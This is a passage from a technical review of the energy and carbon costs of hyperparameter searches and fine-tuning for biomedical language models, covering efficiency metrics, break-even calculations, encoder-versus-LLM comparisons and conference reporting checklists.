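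With the default β of 1, Qwen3 14B scores 0.88 as downloaded, since it has no fine-tuning emissions. Fine-tuning raises the numerator to 0.91, but the 1.05 kg of CO2 that Sudhi and colleagues estimated for the run in Germany cuts the score to 0.45. On a grid that emits 10 g per kWh, the same run would score 0.888, against 0.881 for the downloaded model. Fine-tuning scores higher only below about 13 g per kWh, and nearly all grids emit more than that. Two laboratories with the same results could therefore reach opposite conclusions because of where they are. Measuring C in kWh would remove this difference.

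The cost term also leaves out the hyperparameter search. Moro and colleagues started from Schwartz and colleagues' relation, E · D · H, and dropped H, the number of hyperparameter experiments. A model trained once therefore gets the same score as an equally accurate model chosen from 30 runs. Counting all 30 runs would lower the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B's score from 0.45 to about 0.03.

A second version of the score covers inference, using the emissions of one prediction multiplied by 100 to bring them onto a similar scale to training. It does not depend on the number of predictions, so a model gets the same score whether it labels a thousand abstracts or a billion.

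These faults matter less when choosing settings within a single project. Moro and colleagues fine-tuned eight models to summarise long documents, including biomedical papers, with 1 to 10,000 training examples. Carburacy peaked at around 100 examples for almost all of the models, because beyond that point emissions grew faster than summary quality. At 10,000 examples the base-size models scored better than the large ones. A different β would move the peak, so the finding partly reflects the value they chose.

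### The CIRC rating

Mehditabar, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, proposed Concentric Incremental Rating Circles, or CIRC, which resembles the energy labels on household appliances. It rescales accuracy so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and does the same for energy efficiency, so that the model using the least energy gets 1. It then measures each model's distance from the ideal point, where both values are 1:

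distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²)

The rating depends on the distance from the ideal point. A distance below 0.28 gets a 5 ("very strong"), below 0.57 a 4, below 0.85 a 3, below 1.13 a 2, and anything further away a 1.

Sudhi and colleagues prefer CIRC to the Pareto front because it rates every model. They point out that it gives Qwen3 4B as downloaded a 4, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. But it gives a 2 to both the most accurate model, the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, and the least accurate, Gemma 3 270M as downloaded, with distances of 1.000 and 1.001. This happens because the rescaling always gives the model that uses the most energy an efficiency of 0, so its distance can never be less than 1, however accurate it is. If the study had included a larger model that used 0.4 kWh per pass and scored 88%, the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B would have had a distance of 0.23 and a rating of 5.

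Adding the fine-tuning energy, with one test pass, has an equally strange effect:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Distance, test pass only | Rating | Distance with fine-tuning energy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, as downloaded | 74.7 | 0.845 | 3 | 0.114 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 81.0 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as downloaded | 69.6 | 0.394 | 4 | 0.203 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 70.7 | 0.650 | 3 | 0.437 | 4 |
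| Llama 3.2 3B, as downloaded | 60.9 | 0.382 | 4 | 0.358 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 61.3 | 0.484 | 4 | 0.389 | 4 |

Including fine-tuning energy raises the efficiency rating of the downloaded Qwen3 14B from 3 to 5, which makes sense because it needed no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also rises, from 3 to 4, even though the calculation adds 1.07 kWh to its energy use. Fine-tuning Qwen3 14B used so much more energy that it stretched the scale, which makes the other models look efficient.

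The formula also gives accuracy and efficiency equal weight. Sudhi and colleagues tried weights of 0.7 and 0.3, then reversed them, and found the middle ratings largely stable, but a formula can't determine the right weights for a hospital. Mehditabar and colleagues proposed a second rating, OTER, that avoids setting a weight by hand. It fits a curve to the models being compared to estimate the accuracy expected at each level of efficiency. It therefore judges each model against the typical trade-off among existing models, which may not be a good one.

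### Spreading a search over its predictions

The results of all five measures depend on whether they count training, inference or both. Kaplan and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, although their example covers only inference and leaves out the Bayesian search used to tune BERT and the other four models. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) leaves out full fine-tuning because its energy use varies so much with the hardware and the optimisation strategy.

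The energy of the search can instead be spread over the predictions that the model will make:

energy per prediction = (search energy / number of predictions) + inference energy

Wang and colleagues measured the energy BERT uses for both fine-tuning and inference, but they give two inference figures for each dataset. For MNLI these are 7.3 × 10⁻³ and 0.70 × 10⁻³ kWh per 1,000 examples. The larger figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, since it is nine times the figure for RTE, a similar task with longer texts. The calculations here use the lower set, from the table that compares inference with fine-tuning per 1,000 examples. That table gives 0.76 × 10⁻³ kWh for entity recognition on CoNLL-2003.

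At that rate, the 0.9 kWh search uses as much energy as about 1.2 million predictions:

| Sentences labelled | Energy of the predictions (kWh) | Search as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1.2 million | 0.9 | 50% |
| 200 million | 152 | 0.6% |

The last row is roughly the number of sentences from PubMed abstracts that Grouchy and colleagues used for pretraining. A study that labels only a few thousand sentences spends nearly all its energy on the search, while the search uses very little of the energy in a project that labels all of PubMed.

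The break-even point comes later if the predictions run in batches. Wang and colleagues fed BERT one sentence at a time, which used more energy per sentence than training in batches of 32. If a batched prediction takes a third of the energy of training on the same sentence, the search uses as much energy as about 5 million predictions.

A very large search can use more energy than even a large classification project. The McMaster sweep used an estimated 1,550 kWh. Classifying the 14 million abstracts that Gu and colleagues used to pretrain PubMedBERT would take about 15 kWh at the rate for long texts, or 1% as much as the sweep.

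A search saves energy only if the tuned model replaces one that uses more. The number of uses needed to break even is the one-time energy use divided by the energy saved per use, as with distillation. *ML-Agent* (2025), a study of a fine-tuned model that carries out machine-learning projects, applies the same formula.

The fine-tuned Qwen3 4B matches the accuracy of the downloaded Qwen3 14B within error (74.2% against 74.7%) and uses 0.023 kWh less per test pass. At that rate, it takes 47 passes, or about 230,000 questions, to save the 1.07 kWh used by one fine-tuning run. If reaching that accuracy took a 30-trial search, it would take about 7 million questions to save the energy used by the search.

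Fine-tuning also raised the inference energy of 12 of the 13 models, by as much as 75%. The study does not explain why, but the software may have kept the LoRA matrices separate from the frozen ones. Adding them together after training restores the model's original size and should restore its original energy use. Qwen3 4B would then need 29 passes to save as much energy as its single run used.

The energy used by a hyperparameter search should be spread over only the predictions made before the next search. A laboratory that repeats its search each year as labels accumulate should therefore divide the energy of each search by the number of predictions made that year.

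### A tuned encoder or a prompted large model

Prompting a large language model requires no labelled training set or hyperparameter search, so it uses no energy for fine-tuning. However, each prediction uses more energy than with a fine-tuned model, and the results for entity recognition are often worse.

Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, compared the two approaches on 20 clinical reports from a Lisbon hospital. An oncology specialist had marked 149 mentions of eight types, such as diagnoses, symptoms and medication. MediAlbertina is an encoder, a BERT-style model that labels every token in one pass, and its developers had already pretrained it on Portuguese medical records and fine-tuned it for entity recognition. The four Llama models received written instructions and two worked examples. All five ran on a laptop without a separate GPU:

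| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Time for 20 reports (seconds) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina 1.5B | 43.0 | 32.1 | 65.1 | 79 | 0.0007 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12.3 | 20.6 | 8.7 | 4,897 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 7,476 | 0.062 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.7 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 6,163 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 1,791 | 0.015 |

The encoder was 23 to 95 times as fast as the Llama models and found more than seven times as many of the mentions. It also marked 302 mentions, compared with the specialist's 149, and two thirds of them were wrong. Under a stricter test that required the exact start and end of each mention, its F1 fell to 30.2, and the Llama models scored between 1.7 and 3.7.

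The energy figures are the running times multiplied by an assumed 30 watts, so they add no information beyond the speeds. The Llama runs were slow partly because the program tried each report up to three times if the output was unusable. The comparison also leaves out the energy used to pretrain the encoder, which took about 28 days on one A6000 GPU, or about 200 kWh at the card's rated 300 watts. The encoder would have to process about 280,000 reports to save that much energy compared with the fastest Llama model.

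With only 20 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the encoder's F1 is wide, from 34 to 54, but it is still far from the Llama models' intervals. The result is weak evidence about stronger models, because the Llama models were small, compressed to fit a laptop and already old in 2026.

Larger models do much better after fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares two fine-tuned BERT models with nine open-weight language models on case reports with 113 entity types. Before fine-tuning, the best language model reached an F1 of 33.7, against 83.6 and 84.1 for the BERT models. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models, scoring 88.2 to 91.4. They needed output limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens to fit their long answers, and each generated token takes another pass through the model.

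The most accurate option in late 2026 may be a fine-tuned large model, which takes energy to train and is expensive to run. Even small language models take far more energy to fine-tune than BERT. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* estimates 4.57 kWh for Qwen2.5 0.5B, about 220 times as much as a BERT run on CoNLL-2003, though on more data and for five times as many epochs. Whether four to seven points of F1 are worth it depends on the number of texts and how serious a missed mention is.

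For classification into fixed categories, the large model may be no more accurate. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 on DBPedia, which contains encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. The encoders cost $7 to $11 per million requests, and the prompted models cost $463 to $2,702. The best encoder was at least as accurate as the prompted models. Adding examples to the prompt roughly quadrupled its length without closing the gap. Prices are only a loose guide to energy, and newer models may be cheaper or better.

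In *MELABenchv1* (2025), a study of Maltese, fine-tuning took orders of magnitude more computation than a single prediction, but prompting large models became much less efficient as the number of predictions grew. Prompting usually uses less energy than a search when there are only a few hundred texts, while a tuned encoder is usually the better choice for millions of short texts with a fixed set of labels.

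### Arguments for and against large searches

One search emits very little, and people often use this to defend searching. At the world average of 475 g per kWh, the 0.9 kWh search emits about 0.4 kg of CO2e. Wang and colleagues argue that these small amounts add up, because a few organisations pretrain models while a great many fine-tune them. If a thousand groups each ran the five-model comparison of 13 kWh, they would use 13,000 kWh, as much as pretraining BERT 35 times, and emit about 6 tonnes, which is still modest for a thousand research projects. The objection is strongest where groups tune the same model on the same data because nobody published the settings. Publishing them would avoid the repeats without anyone giving up a useful search.

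In medicine, accuracy can be worth much more than the electricity used to gain it. Suppose a hospital's reports contain 5,000 adverse drug reactions, and a search as large as the McMaster sweep raises recall by one percentage point. The model then finds 50 more reactions. At the world average carbon intensity of electricity, the search emits about 740 kg of CO2e, or about 15 kg per additional reaction, which many doctors would accept.

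The gain has to be real, though, and the McMaster sweep probably gained less than half a point over an ordinary run on similar papers. The search also has to be the least energy-intensive way to raise recall. Lowering the decision threshold raises recall without any training, but produces more false alarms. The model also has to reach the people who would act on its output, because a better score in a paper does not by itself help them find reactions. Even if all these conditions hold, they justify only the trials that produced the gain.

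Large searches may also exclude small laboratories. Moro and colleagues argue that hardware demands confine research to large companies, and they tested models under conditions they consider typical of smaller organisations, such as GPUs with 12 GB of memory and 100 training examples. The McMaster sweep would take one GPU about seven months, so a laboratory with a single card could not realistically run or check it. This objection hardly applies to a PubMedBERT search on 100 examples, which takes less than six hours.

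For larger models, memory has been a bigger barrier than energy. According to the review by Elvas and Carvalho, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B needs more than 140 GB of GPU memory. QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen parameters as 4-bit numbers, needs about 13 GB. In one study in the review, a model trained with QLoRA in 24 hours on a consumer graphics card outperformed BioBERT and PubMedBERT at biomedical entity recognition. At 24 hours per trial, a 30-trial search would take a month.

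Some researchers think the effort spent on hyperparameter search would do more good elsewhere. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reviews work showing that inference increasingly dominates AI's emissions, and that running a 70-billion-parameter model on newer GPUs with 8-bit numbers takes about a tenth of the energy per token that a similar model needed on older ones. No hyperparameter search over BERT could save as much. Tuning the software that runs a model can also quickly save as much energy as the tuning uses. In *LLM-Guided Runtime Parameter Optimization for Energy-Efficient Model Inference* (2026), a search over such settings used about 0.6 kWh, including an estimate for the language model that proposed them, and the settings it found saved that much after six workloads.

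Das, Joshi and Ghosh (2026), in *Can We Optimize the Performance-Carbon Emission Break-Even Point?*, tried to reduce inference emissions by adding a penalty for predicted energy use to the fine-tuning objective. They tested three models on three subjects from MMLU. The best result was for Qwen2.5 14B on abstract algebra, where F1 rose by 3.5 points and emissions fell by 3.5%, saving about 0.0001 kWh over the 100 test questions. At that rate, the model would have to answer about 2.4 million questions to save the energy used by one extra fine-tuning run like the one Sudhi and colleagues measured for Qwen3 14B, and choosing the strength of the penalty took several such runs. Differences this small could also be measurement noise.

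The argument for concentrating on inference applies only to models that go into use. Many fine-tuned biomedical models only label a test set, and for those the search accounts for almost all the energy their developers can control.

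## Reporting the cost of a search

Readers of a tuning paper can judge whether the search was worth its energy only if the authors report how much it used. Most authors publish the winning score and settings but not the runs it took to find them. *Green AI* makes the best-known case for reporting the resources used, and the main objections concern which measure to use and whether readers can trust the numbers.

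### What Green AI asked for

Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and noted the main contribution each one claimed. Accuracy was the goal in 90% of the papers from ACL (language processing), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers argued for a new efficiency result.

Schwartz and colleagues wanted authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model. Other researchers could then treat the price as a baseline to improve on. They also argued that cheaper research would open the field to students and laboratories without large budgets. They asked for these figures:

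- the number of floating-point operations behind a result, added up over all the tuning experiments
- the accuracy reached at each search budget, which the expected-best formula gives
- the accuracy reached with different amounts of training data

Later evidence gives some support to the point about budgets. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, compared the GPUs reported in language-processing papers with the number of citations the papers received. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the total GPU capacity but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Those papers were still somewhat more likely to be highly cited, with 14.5% in the most-cited tenth compared with 9.1% of the rest. The comparison does not account for how long the machines ran.

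### Why operations

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, years and hardware. They compared five:

| Measure | In its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | It is the quantity to reduce | Changes with the local grid and the time of day |
| Electricity | GPUs often report it, and it does not depend on the grid | Changes with the hardware |
| Running time | A faster model does less work, other things being equal | Changes with the hardware and with other jobs on the machine |
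| Number of parameters | Does not depend on the hardware | Models of equal size can do different amounts of work |
| Floating-point operations | Measures the work itself, on any hardware | Ignores memory use, and changes with the code |

The cost of a search can be reported as a number of operations, counted by adding up the additions and multiplications in each part of the model. For language models, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) recommends a simpler estimate of about two operations per parameter for each token processed. Training takes about three times as many.

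The 13 kWh search from the earlier worked example trains for 2,700 epochs on 10,000 sentences. At 53 tokens per sentence, including padding, that is 1.4 billion tokens. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, so the search takes roughly 6 × 110 million × 1.4 billion ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations on any GPU.

### Do operations predict energy?

Operation counts predict energy use poorly when the hardware changes. McGinness and colleagues give a conversion factor of 6.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per kWh, based on figures published by Nvidia. By that factor the search would use 0.14 kWh, about a ninetieth of the 13 kWh. They meant the factor for running large models on recent data-centre chips, whereas the 13 kWh comes from measurements of a whole machine with an older GPU that did not reach its rated speed.

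Operation counts can mislead even on a single GPU. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an earlier study of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image models. They changed the shape of a layer while keeping its number of operations constant, and timed each version 2,000 times on an RTX 4090. Layers with equal counts took different times, because a GPU can do some of the arithmetic in parallel more easily than the rest. The earlier study's formula to correct for this generally underestimated the times on the newer GPU. Barba Roque and Cruz measured time, not energy, and did not test language models.

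Two models with the same operation count can also use very different amounts of energy if one fetches data from the computer's main memory more often. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), each fetch takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation.

The objection is weaker for trials of one model on one machine. In Wang and colleagues' BERT measurements, energy per padded token varied by less than a fifth across eight datasets, so a count of tokens or operations would have ranked those runs well by energy. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) calls energy a bad measure of a method's efficiency, because it depends on the hardware, but an excellent measure of a particular experiment's footprint. A tuning paper can report both energy and a count of operations or padded tokens. Padded tokens are easier to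 count than operations and serve the same purpose for models of one type.

### Carbon and the local grid

A wasteful search can have low carbon emissions if it ran on a clean grid. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the emissions of trained models, attributes most of the variation to training time and the carbon intensity of the energy source, and less to hardware power. McGinness and colleagues propose requiring every paper to report its total CO2 emissions, but acknowledge that judging efficiency by this number may be unfair to researchers who have older equipment or work in countries with dirtier grids.

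Publishing the energy use and carbon intensity beside the emissions removes most of the problem. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) does this in its impact statement. The main experiments took 114 hours, used 71 kWh and emitted 2.56 kg of CO2e at the Swedish average of 36 g per kWh. A smaller set used 0.24 kWh in Denmark, at 143 g per kWh. Readers can calculate from these figures that the main experiments would have emitted about 10 kg in Denmark. The statement also names the measuring tool and says that the total excludes emissions from using ChatGPT, which are unknown.

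The questions for authors in *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) cover run time, total kWh and how energy use grows with the size of the data, but also emissions from travel and hardware production. Travel is better listed separately, if at all, because in a combined total it would hide the emissions of most fine-tuning searches. *Counting Carbon* equates 253 tonnes of CO2e with about 100 flights from London to San Francisco, or 2.5 tonnes each. One such flight emits about 260 times the 9.8 kg that the 13 kWh search would emit in Pittsburgh with a PUE of 1.59.

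### Effort and misuse

Reporting takes time, and some developers call it impractical for large projects. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) responds with a stage-by-stage account of a project that used 8.3 million GPU-hours. It suggests that developers who cannot do the same should at least report the resources used in development as a multiple of those used in the final training. Reporting a fine-tuning search takes much less work. A single tracker can record the total, and many clusters already log GPU-hours for each job.

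A harder objection is that readers repeat rough numbers without their caveats. More than 1,000 papers cite Strubell and colleagues' 2019 study for the emissions of machine learning, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The study's best-known figure, for an architecture search, was 88 times too high. In 2026, *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* still repeats the study's comparison with the lifetime emissions of several cars. It notes that later work refined the estimates, but does not mention the size of the error.

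This example is a better reason to publish energy figures than to withhold them. The developers of the architecture search had given no energy figure, so Strubell and colleagues had to estimate it from outside. Even a rough total from the developers' own logs would probably have been much closer. A published figure should come with its method, so that readers can tell whether it was metered or calculated from rated power.

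### What a biomedical tuning paper should state

The items below fit in a short paragraph or a small table in an appendix.

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every hyperparameter, its values or range, and the search method | To repeat the search, or to skip the parts that made no difference |
| Trials | The number run, including crashed, early-stopped and abandoned ones | To compare models at equal budgets |
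| Seeds | How many for each configuration, and whether the final runs used new ones | To separate good settings from luck |
| Hardware and software | GPU model, GPUs per trial, library versions, numerical precision | To convert the cost to another machine |
| GPU-hours | The total over all trials | To estimate the energy independently |
| Energy | Total kWh, the tool and its version, and any correction | To compare it with other uses of electricity |
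| Place and carbon intensity | Grams of CO2e per kWh, with source and year | To recalculate the emissions for another grid |
| PUE | The value, and whether the kWh already include it | To avoid counting cooling twice or not at all |
| Score at default settings | On the test set | To see what the search added |
| Score after the search | On the same test set, with the same number of seeds | To see what the search added |
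| Spread | Standard deviation over the new seeds | To see whether the gain could be chance |

If space is short, GPU-hours and the name of the GPU are the most useful details to report, because they are enough for a rough energy estimate, as with the McMaster sweep.

Software versions are easy to forget to report. Barba Roque and Cruz could not find out which deep-learning library or drivers the earlier study had used. The published code also multiplied every predicted time by 0.0375, a factor the paper never mentioned. They had to make assumptions about all of this, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference comes from the new GPU.

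### A model statement

For the 13 kWh search, the statement could read:

> The search covered five pretrained models, three epoch counts (3, 5 and 10), five learning rates from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and two warmup ratios (0 and 0.1), with a batch size of 16 and three seeds per configuration. Seven of the 450 trials crashed. The trials took 26 GPU-hours on one Quadro RTX 8000 and used 13 kWh, according to CodeCarbon readings multiplied by 1.059 after a check against a wall meter. The machine is in Pittsburgh, where the grid emits 475 g of CO2e per kWh, and the data centre's PUE is 1.59, so the search emitted about 9.8 kg of CO2e. Over five new seeds, the selected model had a mean test F1 of 84.2 (standard deviation 0.6) with its recommended settings and 84.9 (0.6) with the tuned settings. These ten runs used a further 0.2 kWh.

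The scores and the crashes are invented, and the rest follows the worked example. A real statement would also include the CodeCarbon version and the source of the carbon intensity figure.

A reader can tell from these five sentences that the search gained 0.7 points, less than the 0.9 or so that five seeds can reliably detect at this spread. It used about 19 kWh per point, if the gain is real.

The spread also allows a formal choice between the two settings. McGinness and colleagues propose the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job", a rule for picking the cheapest model that is about as good as the best one. A model with score A and uncertainty ΔA is acceptable if

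A(best) − A ≤ √(ΔA(best)² + ΔA²)

and the rule picks the acceptable model with the lowest cost. Here the limit is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85, so the recommended settings are acceptable, and they needed no search. The rule has a weakness that matters for small biomedical datasets. The noisier the scores, the wider the limit, so a laboratory that measures its models badly will find nearly all of them acceptable.

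McGinness and colleagues also suggest a standard number for training efficiency, k. They fit a curve to the model's accuracy A during training:

A = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A_max is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, t is the energy used or CO2 emitted so far, and t₀ shifts the start of the curve. A higher k means that the model approaches its final accuracy with less energy or CO2. In tests on six models, including DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, those with a higher k emitted less CO2. But k describes a single training run, so a model chosen from 450 trials gets the same k as if it had been trained only once. If t is in grams of CO2, k also changes with the carbon intensity of the electricity grid. Reporting k could supplement the total energy or CO2 for a search but cannot replace it.

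### The whole development of Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues estimated that developing Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, used 12.3 GWh of electricity and emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO2e. Their estimate covers everything from the first experiments to the finished models. The same amount of electricity would power about 950,000 hyperparameter searches at 13 kWh each.

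Only 17.8% of the GPU-hours went into the final training runs. The other 82.2% went into development, which includes hyperparameter searches, failed runs and experiments with different mixtures of training data:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share outside the final runs | All ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Further pretraining on selected data, and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | 40 |
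| Fine-tuning on example answers | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | 11 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Pretraining has the lowest share because its final runs are so long. The later stages are more like biomedical fine-tuning, with short final runs and many attempts. The corresponding ratio for the 13 kWh search is about 270, since the winning run used at most 0.049 kWh. Reports should therefore give the kWh alongside the multiplier, because the multiplier alone makes a tiny search look far worse than the development of Olmo 3.

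The table leaves out the 4.9 million GPU-hours the team used to generate synthetic training data on a supercomputer. Judging by the emissions, that work used about 2 GWh. With it included, the final runs used 1.95 of the total 12.3 GWh, or 16%, so reporting only those runs would understate the energy more than sixfold.

Reporting by stage also revealed a difference that a single total would have hidden. Developers often release a model in two versions, one that answers directly and one that first writes out long reasoning. After the stages that both versions shared, the final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version used 98,464 kWh, compared with 5,659 kWh for the direct version. Most of the difference came from generating long answers during reinforcement learning.

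The totals are partly estimates. Morrison and colleagues measured the power of the GPUs on their main cluster several times a second or more, then multiplied it by 1.74 to include the rest of each server and by a PUE of 1.2. The factor of 1.74 is a published estimate for AI data centres, and the two factors together account for just over half of the result. The figures also combine hyperparameter searches with other experiments, so tuning alone took less than 82.2%.

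The share is higher than in the group's earlier report on models trained mainly by pretraining, where development took about half of the compute. The group attributes the rise to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The share also agrees with an outside estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up only 10 to 23% of the research computing budget at three large AI companies.

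### What conferences ask for

Authors who submit to ACL and its sister conferences fill in a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles their peer review. Three of its questions cover a search:

- C1 is about the number of parameters, the total computing budget, such as GPU-hours, and the hardware. The budget should include all experiments and not only the final runs, and an estimate is acceptable.
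- C2 is about the hyperparameter search and the best values. Authors should describe searches that they stopped early or that did not lead to the best result.
- C3 is about error bars, and whether each score is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has a similar item on computing resources. Authors should give the hardware type, the compute for each run and an estimated total, and disclose whether the project needed more compute than the paper reports, such as for failed experiments.

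Neither checklist has a question about kWh or carbon. The ACL guidance mentions environmental impact only as one example of a possible risk, and the NeurIPS examples of harm to society do not include it. An author who answers all these questions well has covered most of the items for a tuning paper, but not energy, carbon or PUE.

Both conferences accept "no" if the authors justify it. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, and ACL Rolling Review does the same to submissions that systematically lack section references or justifications. The ACL checklists have also been public since 2025. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that each accepted paper would include its completed checklist, starting with EMNLP, another ACL conference.

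### How many papers comply

McGinness and colleagues used a language model to read all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported the computational cost of their methods in some way, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. They chose the model by running eight candidates on 200 of the papers and taking the smallest of the five that agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This check did not compare the models with human readers, so the 40% is approximate, but the gap between 40% and 1% is too large to be an artefact.

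Chen and colleagues counted how many of 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL reported the GPUs used, and checked their extraction method against 400 papers labelled by hand. The share that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

Naming the GPU does not show how much computing a search used, because the search could have run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues read the GPU passages of 240 papers that reported GPU use. Only 92 of them (38%) gave any indication of how much computing the work took, such as running time, number of runs or tokens. Since half of all papers named a GPU, this suggests that about one in five of all papers gave any such indication. The details varied too much for the team to convert them into a common unit such as GPU-hours.

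Biomedical tuning studies may do no better, since none of the five compared earlier gave an energy figure.

The quality of the answers is another problem. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 responses from the checklists of 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" to be poor because they were very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions, and 53% of authors dismissed the question about the risks of their work, which is the only question where the ACL guidance mentions environmental impact.
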